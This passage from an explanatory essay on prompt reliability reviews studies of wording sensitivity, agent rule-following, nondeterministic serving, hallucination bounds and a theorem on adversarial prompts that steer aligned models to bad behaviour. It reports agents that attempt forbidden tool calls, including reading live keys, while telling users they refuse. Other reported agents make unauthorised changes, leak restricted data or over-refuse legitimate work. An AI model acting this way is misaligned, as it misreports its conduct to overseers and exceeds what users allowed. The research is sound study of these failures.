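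A deployer who reads only an agent's replies can also record failures as successes, because a model may attempt a forbidden call and then refuse the request in its final text. Even with the safety paragraph, the researchers found 219 runs in which this happened. With the tool-use paragraph, GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs that ended in a refusal.

In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was a jailbreak and that it should follow security practices. It then tried to read four live passwords and keys with a tool, reasoning that the access controls would deal with anything improper. The controls blocked those calls, but other runs of the experiment had no controls. A rough keyword search classified 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as cases like this, in which the model acknowledges a risk and goes ahead. If that is approximately right, an instruction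 to watch for manipulation would have helped little in those runs, since the model had already detected it.

### The same request in other words

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each for every wording of the prompt. Starting the prompt with "Please answer" rather than "I order you to answer" made no significant difference to the overall score, but it sometimes made a large difference on single questions. The success rate on one question was 61 percentage points higher with one of the two phrasings, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other phrasing. These are the extremes among 198 comparisons, but gaps that large over 100 runs are hard to attribute to chance.

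Prescribing a format for the answer in the prompt affected consistency more than accuracy. It raised the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points, but hardly changed the share it got right on most runs. Someone who tested each question only once would probably have missed this gain, which matters when every call has to succeed.

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) quantifies the pattern seen in the politeness test. Across four models, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, meaning that a wording that helped on one example hurt on another. The share was above 70% on two of the language tasks. A deployer who switches to the wording with the best average will therefore probably break some inputs that worked before. The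 deployer can find those inputs by comparing the two prompts' results on each input, but not by comparing averages.

Changing the prompt affects newer models' scores much less on some tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 law-school admission questions with no system prompt, an expert persona and a constrained format. GPT-5 answered 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% correctly, and Claude Opus 4 answered 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. The researchers classify the results as equivalent within two percentage points. That margin is sensible for comparing accuracy, but GPT-5's failure rate was only about 1.2%, so a change in wording could double its failures and still fall within the margin.

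Open-ended tasks leave more room for wording to show an effect than multiple-choice questions on which models score near-perfectly. *AlienBench* scores the novelty of invented organisms. Across six wordings, average scores ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra, which are among the most capable models of late 2026. Each rewording's average is based on ten responses, so part of the spread is chance. Novelty scores are not failure rates, but if a deployer required a minimum score, the choice between synonyms would affect how often the model reached it.

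In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) ran each prompt ten times to separate the effect of wording from chance. Two prompts, intended to be equivalent, asked models to pick the top 20 genes from a table of statistics. Each model's answers barely changed between runs of the same prompt. Riasat measured agreement between the two prompts as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Agreement was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3. A score of 0.08 means that two lists of 20 share only three genes.

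A team that checked only for repeatability would have approved either of Gemini's lists. Riasat acknowledges that one wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so Gemini may have responded to a real difference in the instructions, though the person who wrote the prompts meant them to ask for the same thing. Claude's perfect agreement doesn't show that its answers were good either. In a separate test of whether the models used only genes from the table, every Claude run returned 20 genes that weren't in it. These failures were systematic, so repeating or rewording the prompt would not have exposed them without a check against the table. The experiment used one dataset, so the ranking of the three models may not hold on others.

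Unless each prompt is run repeatedly, random variation can be mistaken for an effect of wording. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models looked at eye-test charts and named the direction in which the symbols pointed. In its fast mode, Grok gave the same answer to two versions of the prompt on only 42% of charts. However, when different people gave it the same prompt, they got the same answer only 50% of the time, so most of the disagreement may have had nothing to do with the wording. In the mode that writes out reasoning first, agreement between prompts rose to 100% for Grok but fell from 75% to 50% for Gemini, so longer reasoning evidently does not make every model more consistent.

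Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for more general patterns across 50 open models. They split the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question. For example, "green" and "hand" together contribute to the meaning "beginner" in a way that neither word does alone. They then made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and measured how much the contributions shifted. The contributions shifted less in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Including worked examples in the prompt also reduced the shifts, and is one of the few remedies here that a deployer can apply without changing the model.

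Qin and colleagues' more troubling finding is that most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. They interpret this as a hidden instability that tests of outputs miss, but the cause may be less alarming. Each contribution is a sum of many model outputs with alternating signs, so small changes in the outputs can add up to a large change in one contribution and cancel out in the total. This would also fit their finding that combinations of many words are the least stable. A failure rate depends only on the total, and whether unstable contributions predict failures on new inputs is still an open question.

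### What else is in the context

The deployer writes the system prompt, but by the time an agent acts, most of its context may consist of emails, records and its own earlier steps. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much this other material can matter. It tested 11 models on 201 ordinary office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, with no attacker and no harmful request. The system prompt told the agents to ask a short question whenever a request was ambiguous. Requests were ambiguous in 45 of the tasks. For example, a user wanted Alice's "Q3 Plan" email forwarded, but the thread contained two emails with that subject.

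The agents acted without asking in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The instruction was the same throughout, but its effect varied with the records around the request. Agents ignored it in 10.6% of runs when the item in question stood more or less alone, and in 76.1% when the item belonged to an email thread, a recurring series of meetings or a group of linked tickets. The 76.1% figure comes from only eight tasks, which may have been harder in other ways. Still, a deployer who had tested the instruction only on isolated items would have greatly overestimated how often agents follow it.

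Across all 201 tasks, 15.2% of runs changed something the user hadn't authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. The rate was 8.4% without the ambiguous tasks. Of the figures from the experiments described here, these are the closest to everyday work, although every task contained a deliberate trap.

An agent's earlier actions can also make it less likely to follow an instruction, even when those actions were correct. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tests small models that run on a user's device and decide which data may go to a larger model in the cloud. In one pair of episodes, a Qwen3.5-4B model correctly released two email addresses and then released a third that was restricted, but it refused the same request when the earlier questions had been about room numbers. Both episodes began with two harmless questions,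 so the difference came from the content of the earlier turns rather than their number. In Nemotron-3.5, another small model, earlier correct releases raised violations roughly tenfold with one way of calling tools.

The Bayesian account of context would predict this. Correct releases are evidence that the model releases whatever is requested, and nothing in the history is evidence against that pattern. When the researchers replaced the earlier release with a decision to skip the item or ask about it, the models tended to repeat that decision at the restricted item. If violations are rare to begin with, a tenfold rise is a shift of about 2.3 in log-odds, larger than the 1.8 shift that the safety paragraph produced in the other direction for GPT-5.2. The two results come from very different models and tasks, but they suggest that a few routine turns can cancel the effect of a carefully written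 paragraph. Cartagena and Teixeira always put the safety paragraph at the end of the system prompt, so their results don't show whether it would work as well earlier in the prompt or before a long conversation.

Worked examples can make a model more or less reliable. They made the models that Qin and colleagues tested more consistent, but misled the on-device models when every precedent supported release. Including examples in which the right action is to refuse or ask would presumably help the on-device models, although it might also make them refuse too often.

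Sometimes the context lacks a fact that a rule depends on. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance restricted to managers and the personnel department, but the file listing doesn't show the restriction. Across 60 such cases, five current models broke the company's policy in 95.3% of 300 runs. Putting the policy rules into the prompt reduced this to 40.7%.

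That is a large reduction given that the agents still couldn't see which files and people the rules covered. They must have relied on hints in the user's message or become more suspicious in general. Better wording of the rules can't reliably prevent the remaining failures, because an agent that doesn't know a file's status can only guess or ask. The remedy here is to give the agent the missing fact, or to let a program that has it make the decision. Long sessions make the problem worse. In another of Wu and Gong's cases, an agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential report, and is then asked to send an outside partner a summary of both. Each reading is harmless by itself, but the combination breaks the policy.

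Small error rates also add up over longer tasks. Shang and colleagues tested their trained guard on recorded agent runs from a separate benchmark, with about 15 calls per run, and it raised at least one false alarm in 12 of 18 legitimate runs. A false-alarm rate of 7% per call would be enough to produce that result if the errors were independent. The same arithmetic applies to a prompt with many rules. If an agent broke each of ten rules in 2% of runs, independently, it would break at least one in 18% of runs. This assumes that adding a rule doesn't make the agent worse at following the others, which a deployer would have to test.

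### How far failures fell and at what cost

In these experiments, stating an unfamiliar rule reduced violations much more than repeating a familiar one. The rules in Wu and Gong's prompt divided the odds of a violation by about 30. For Shang and colleagues the factor was in the hundreds, though their selected baseline inflates it. Cartagena and Teixeira's safety paragraph, which told the models little that was new, reduced the odds by factors of 2.3 to 6. The models and tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the difference makes sense. An agent that has never received a rule will break it whenever a user asks for something it forbids, so the first mention corrects many runs at once. The remaining failures are mostly ones in which the agent broke a rule that was already in its context.

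With the rules or the reminder in place, forbidden actions still occurred in 5% to 62% of runs, depending on the model and the test. All three experiments used requests that invite a violation, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, but they show that such instructions regularly fail in the situations they are meant for.

The drawbacks are harder to compare, because violations can fall when a model judges better or when it does less. Shang and colleagues' agent refused almost 9% of legitimate requests once it had the rules, and DeepSeek's unexpected improvement came mostly from making fewer tool calls. A deployer who counts only violations can't distinguish these cases from better judgement.

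In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a prompt that required confirmation reduced the share of GPT-5.4's runs with unauthorised changes visible to outsiders, such as an email to the wrong customer, from 12.2% to zero on 115 tasks. Zero in 115 runs doesn't establish a rate of zero, and unauthorised changes of all kinds, including those inside the company, still occurred in 5.2% of runs. The share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. In total, 14 fewer runs had an external mistake and 19 fewer tasks were finished. That may be worthwhile when an email to the wrong customer would do serious harm, and some of the 19 may only have been waiting for the user to answer a question.

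## Whether a prompt can make a failure impossible

However many test runs a prompt passes, only a proof could show that it makes a failure impossible, or that no prompt can.

### The positive-probability argument

The simplest argument that no prompt can do it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, because $e^{s/T}$ is positive for any finite score $s$.
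2. A prompt changes only the model's input. The scores change with it, but the softmax turns the new scores into positive probabilities too.
3. Under plain sampling, the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive.
4. Therefore every finite output keeps a positive probability after every prompt, including the outputs that count as failures.

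Kalai and Vempala (2024) make a version of this point in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and add that failures will be rare if the probability is small.

The argument is valid, but on real hardware its first premise is only nearly true. The common 32-bit number format can't represent a positive value below about $10^{-45}$, so at temperature 1, a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest score gets a computed probability of exactly zero. A deployer can't rely on these zeros, because they result from rounding and a different context can raise the token's score.

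A bigger weakness is that the argument doesn't establish how large the probability of failure is. If a failure has a probability of 1 in $10^{30}$ per request, a service that answered a billion requests a day for a century would have about a 4 in $10^{17}$ chance of producing it at least once, which is positive but too small to matter in practice.

Showing that one harmful text is extremely unlikely is weak evidence that a failure is rare, because many different outputs can count as the same failure. If a model writes a reply of 100 tokens and each token had a 50% chance, that exact reply had a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$, yet the model produces some reply this unlikely every time. An agent can delete a database with many different commands, after many different opening remarks, and the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all these outputs.

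The argument does prove that when a system samples from the full softmax, no prompt can guarantee anything about the model's text by construction. This is equally true of a careful prompt and an empty one, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The argument also covers only the model's text. If the surrounding software has no permission to delete anything, the data survives even if the model writes a delete command.

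### Exact zeros from the decoder

The third premise fails when the decoder doesn't sample from all the tokens. In the earlier example, three tokens had probabilities of 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. Sampling from the top two gives the last one a probability of exactly zero, and greedy decoding gives the last two a probability of zero. An instruction that makes a harmful token less likely may push it below the cutoff. So in a single fixed context, a prompt and a truncating decoder can together make an output impossible.

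That is not a guarantee because the cutoff is relative, and another user's message may lift the harmful token back above it. To rule this out, the deployer would have to check every possible context. A decoder that admits only text fitting a fixed grammar avoids this problem, but then the grammar excludes the output without any help from the prompt.

Greedy decoding also turns a slight preference for a wrong answer into a certainty. Suppose an agent's success depends on one token. On 95% of inputs the wrong token has a probability of 10%, and on the other 5% it has a probability of 60% and ranks first. Plain sampling fails in 12.5% of runs and greedy decoding in 5%. Now suppose the wrong token has a probability of 1% on 80% of inputs and 60% on the other 20%. Sampling fails in 12.8% of runs, but greedy decoding fails in 20%. In both cases, greedy decoding fails every time on the same inputs.

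### Why temperature zero still varies

In theory, greedy decoding gives one output a probability of 1 and every other output a probability of 0. On real servers, the output can still vary because the server's load affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers, and that order can change the sum. In an extreme case, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server returns identical results for identical batches, but a user can't control which other requests are in the batch.

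The 1,000 identical requests in the Thinking Machines experiment were about the physicist Richard Feynman. Where the completions first differed, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding should have produced the same continuation every time. Fixing the random-number generator's seed would not help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls the random draws used in sampling, and this variation arises in the arithmetic before any draw.

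Rounding noise mostly affects which token is chosen when the top candidates have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured its effect on individual token probabilities and found it negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise is therefore unlikely to make the model choose a one-in-a-million token. But a failure that greedy decoding excludes by a narrow margin may come back when the server is busy.

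Besides load, reusing saved work can also cause answers to differ. Servers often save their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it for later requests, which changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending every request alone, so that other users can't influence the result. It also cites a study in which scores on standard tests moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

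Engineers can remove the variation, but doing so slows the server. In Thinking Machines' speed test, 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 with the improved version of its repeatable software. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing repeatable output forced the whole batch onto slower programs and cut the server's output by 56%. It suggests this slowdown may be why operators use repeatable mode mainly for debugging and verification. The slowdown may be shrinking, since *CoRun* (2026) reports 15–324% more output than the earlier method by controlling the shape of each computation.

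Repeatability helps reliability in one way, because a single test shows what the system will do with that exact context. Whether the answer is correct is a separate question, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) treats it separately. The two Feynman completions, for example, differed but were both true, because Queens is part of New York City.

### A minimum rate of false statements

Kalai and Vempala go beyond the positive-probability argument by deriving a minimum rate for one kind of failure, the plausible falsehoods known as hallucinations. They assume the easiest conditions for the model, in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, meaning no rule connects them. The paper's example is a sentence about what somebody had for lunch, where and why.

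The bound depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the claims it generates with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability.

Some facts in real text will be missing from any training set. Statisticians estimate how common such unseen facts are from the share of facts that the sample contains exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. A calibrated model has to give unseen claims roughly the weight they have in real text. But it has no means of telling true ones from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so most of the unseen claims it generates are false. With 99% probability over the choice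 of training data, and if no single unseen fact is much likelier than the rest,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. For lunches, the possible falsehoods outnumber the facts so heavily that the third term almost vanishes. For birthdays there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The term is then 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is useless unless more than 82% of the facts appear only once.

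Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, repair this and bring in prompts and the answer "I don't know". They start from an easier task, sorting valid responses from errors. Any language model can do this sorting: it accepts a response if it gives it more than a certain probability, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of cases the model sorts wrongly in a half-and-half mixture of valid responses and random errors, then the share of errors in what it generates satisfies

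$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta.$$

Here $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the valid and erroneous responses to prompt $c$, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training text give to the responses the model accepts. For arbitrary facts, the result becomes

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

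where $N$ is the number of training examples and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data.

Suppose a model learns birthdays from 100 million examples, and 20% of these concern a person whose birthday appears only once. The second term is 2/364, or 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model will give a false birthday in at least 18% of its responses. With a million examples the proven minimum is 7.7%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, which is no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum under these assumptions.

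A minimum error rate of 18% is large enough to matter in practice, but it applies only to a narrow class of models. If $\delta$ in the example were 0.18 instead of zero, the minimum would disappear. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training for helpfulness and accuracy does not keep $\delta$ small. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, and few deployers use those.

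The bound also doesn't determine what a prompt can achieve, because its error rate is an average over questions drawn from the same population as the training examples. When a deployer puts a page of instructions before each question, the resulting inputs no longer come from that population. Kalai and colleagues expect errors to become more frequent when questions differ from the training data. This is plausible for odd questions, but an instruction to abstain is also a difference, and it could reduce errors.

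The bound doesn't cover every kind of fact either. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about facts that appear repeatedly in training, such as the titles of published articles, or about arithmetic. Models still make these errors, but better models avoid some of them. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

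### Abstaining as a way out

Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It needs a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. But that system is accurate because it looks things up, whereas a deployer who has only a prompt has to rely on the model to recognise what it doesn't know. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday with the words "If you know, just respond with DD-MM", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

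"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess because developers train them to pass tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn none, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90% the deduction is 9 points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average, while one with a 95% chance gains half a point. A test-taker that can judge its chance of being right will answer only when that chance is above the target.

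Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested whether a model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a target stated in the prompt. They gave Qwen3-14B factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, with targets of 65% and 85%. The prompt also included two worked examples and asked for a brief answer or "IDK". A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and followed the instruction would be wrong in fewer than 35% of its answers at the 65% target and fewer than 15% at the 85% target. Qwen3-14B answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions, and 42.9% of those answers were wrong. It answered 57.1% of the NQ-Open questions, and 74.1% of those answers were wrong. Under the scoring rule, it would have scored higher on both sets by never answering.

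The true error rates are probably lower, because the automatic grader accepted only listed wordings. A review of 150 responses from related runs found that 40 of the 62 the grader had marked wrong were right. The researchers chose that sample to include difficult cases, so it can't be used to correct the totals. The stated number may also have little effect on the model. In two versions that the researchers had trained further on such prompts, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by only about two percentage points when the target rose from 65% to 85%.

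A separately trained selector, which decided which answers to release, did much better. Combining the two rates gives about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions for the instructed model, and 26 right and 4 or 5 wrong for the system with the selector. On NQ-Open, though, 43% of the few answers the selector released were wrong, and the system with the selector also scored below one that never answers.

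In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined why models answer when they shouldn't. They looked at a model's scores for its first token, and subtracted the highest score of any token that begins an abstention from the highest score of any token that begins an answer. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the difference was positive, favouring an answer, on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The models still carried information about which questions had no answer, since in a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was higher for the answerable one 81% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues trace the failures to components in the earlier layers that push towards an answer,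 and find that later components often don't fully counteract them.

These measurements suggest why an instruction to abstain doesn't affect only the unanswerable questions. If it lowered the difference by the same amount for every question, the model would abstain on more unanswerable questions and also on more that it could have answered. The two groups overlap, so no uniform shift can separate them. An instruction might do better, for instance by making the model weigh its own uncertainty more heavily, but Terven and colleagues' results show little sign of this. Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the rates may not carry over, though Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which frontier models also failed to abstain reliably.

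### Inputs that somebody chooses

The hallucination bounds are averages over ordinary questions. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) instead study the effect of the worst possible input. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a behaviour such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it might produce next.

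The central assumption is that the model's distribution over texts is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the bad part can be tiny but must be above zero. The bad part's average score must be at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text comes before. The two parts must also stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of the bad part raises the log-odds of that part by more than $\beta$ on average.

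Under these assumptions, for any small $\epsilon$ there is an input after which the model's average score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$. An input of this many sentences is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

This is the log-odds account of prompting applied to someone trying to steer the model toward the wrong concept. The starting log-odds against the bad part are about $\log(1/\alpha)$, and each sentence reduces them by more than $\beta$. The prompt length given by the formula grows only logarithmically as better training reduces $\alpha$. Cutting $\alpha$ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million adds $6.9/\beta$ sentences, and cutting it further to 1 in a billion adds another $6.9/\beta$.

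A second theorem shows that, under some further assumptions, the length of input that suffices for an attack grows roughly in proportion to the length of a protective system prompt. Such a prompt therefore makes an attack longer but can't rule it out if input length is unlimited. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, a protective prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting input length could in theory be a safeguard, since attacks on better-aligned models need longer inputs.

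The theorem depends mostly on the mixture assumption. This assumption requires more than splitting a distribution into two parts, which is always possible, and giving every bad text some probability, which the softmax does. The equation implies that $P(s) \geq \alpha P_-(s)$ for every text $s$, however long. The model may assign a bad text a lower probability than the bad part does, but never by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. Suppose a model returns to good behaviour with 99% probability after every bad sentence. A run of $n$ bad sentences would then have a probability of at most about $0.01^n$, while a bad part that always continues badly might give such a run a high probability. The ratio between the two grows without limit as $n$ increases, so no fixed $\alpha$ satisfies the equation and the theorem doesn't apply.

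Whether real models meet the stronger condition is an empirical question. Nobody can extract the two parts from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes, including a version of Llama 2 they had trained to behave badly. The original model's behaviour moved towards the substitute's roughly as their theory predicts. This is some evidence that real models meet the condition, but it comes from one family of models released in 2023.

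Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that the chance of failure $p(x)$ is high for some input $x$. If customers never write anything like $x$, that input adds almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use. But the theorem is a serious warning where attackers can search for $x$ and send it.

### Which limits a deployer can escape

The results differ in what they rule out and for whom.

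| Result | Rules out a rate of exactly zero? | Minimum of practical size? | Models and inputs | What puts a deployer outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive probability | Yes | No | Any model sampled from the full softmax, on every input | Software that excludes the output or blocks its effect |
| Bounds from facts seen once | Yes, while the bound is above zero | Yes, 18% in the birthday example | Calibrated base models, on arbitrary facts | Later training that gives up calibration, or answers taken only from a database |
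| Behavior Expectation Bounds | Yes, if an attacker can supply long enough inputs | On the chosen input only | Models that fit the mixture assumption | Strict limits on who can add text to the context, and how much |

Restricting the task helps most against the hallucination bounds. The shop's assistant from the earlier example answers questions about orders, and the order records are in its context, so it doesn't have to recall a fact that appeared once in its training data. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors in such cases, because a checker could discard any answer that disagrees with the source. They also note that models sometimes add invented details even when prompted to use only the source. The assistant's error rate therefore has no proven lower or upper bound.

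It could restrict the task further by letting the model choose only among twelve approved replies, with a program that rejects anything else. No customer would then receive an invented delivery date. The model could still choose the wrong reply, and none of these theorems shows how often it would.

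## What a reliability target requires and how rare failures are counted

A shop's assistant that can send only twelve approved replies may still send the wrong one. Before launch, the shop has to decide what rate of wrong replies it will accept and how much testing would show that the assistant stays within that limit.

Engineers often state such limits in nines. Three nines means that 99.9% of calls succeed, and each further nine divides the number of failures by ten. For each level, the table gives the expected number of failures, the chance of completing a long run of steps without a failure, and the number of tests that must all pass to show that level with 95% confidence.

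| Success per call | Failures per million calls | 100 steps without a failure | 1,000 steps without a failure | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 37% | 0.004% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 99.0% | 90% | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 300,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 3,000,000 |

At the shop's 200,000 conversations a month, five nines would mean two failures.

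Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires a shift of about 2.3 in log-odds. Cartagena and Teixeira's safety paragraph shifted GPT-5.2's log-odds by 1.8, about four fifths of that amount. Going from two nines to five would take almost four equally effective paragraphs, if the effect held for rare failures.

### Success over many steps

An agent may make 100 tool calls to finish one task. If each call succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 100 succeed with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of a run without failures, each step may fail with a probability of at most

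$$1 - 0.99^{1/100} \approx 0.0001,$$

or about 1 in 10,000. A target of two nines for the task therefore becomes four nines for the step.

Independence means that a failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at any other. Without it, a 1% failure rate per step can produce very different task success rates. In tasks of 100 steps, 99% of tasks succeed if one task in 100 fails at every step and the others run perfectly, but none succeed if every task has exactly one failed step. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per step keeps task failures to at most 1% even without independence, because the chance that at least one of 100 steps fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances.

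However, the failure rate per step has to come from runs of realistic length, because later steps have more history in their context. In the tests of on-device agents, a history of correct releases made violations more frequent, so a rate measured on the first few steps could be too low for the ninetieth. The calculation can also underestimate how many tasks get finished, since an agent may notice a failed command and repeat it successfully.

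METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes figures that show how much a stricter target shortens the tasks a model can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. Length is measured by how long a human would need. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the model had run the same risk of failure in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The larger drop suggests that some short tasks are hard for the model for reasons unrelated to length.

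Extending the curve to 99% would be little more than a guess. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in that range, so a small change in the model's ability, or in the fit, could move the horizon a long way.

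METR's original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the gap between GPT-5's two horizons equals about ten months of progress. If both horizons grow equally fast, a deployer who needs 80% success would wait that long after models first manage half of the tasks. The wait may be longer for real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal data that the 80% horizon on the company's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's plot predict. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks with a mechanical test of success, while ordinary work is messier.

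*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new tasks are longer and some are more open-ended. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A person has to judge each result in work like this, so counting failures takes a lot of human effort even when they are common.

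### What a clean test record shows

If a system's failure rate is $p$, it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If a person spends a minute on each output, reading them all takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

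A system that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires no failures in 300,000 trials. A system with a tenth of that failure rate still fails the test about one time in four. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a failure rate near 1 in 5.8 million. A tester can plan to allow one failure, but then needs about 474,000 trials to support the same limit.

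The trials also have to be independent draws from the population of inputs. If a team runs 300 inputs 1,000 times each and sees no failures, it has reached the required 300,000 trials in number but has shown only that those 300 inputs rarely fail. If 1 input in 1,000 fails every time, the failure rate is 100 times the target, and a random sample of 300 inputs still has a 74% chance of containing none of the bad ones.

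Repeats are still useful for finding random failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 90 safety prompts many times at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. Models with similar scores on a conventional test, which runs each prompt up to three times, could have substantially different failure rates when each prompt was run many more times. Broadwater treats the runs as independent trials but acknowledges this is an approximation. If conditions on the server affect many runs at once, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

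### An instruction with no observed failures

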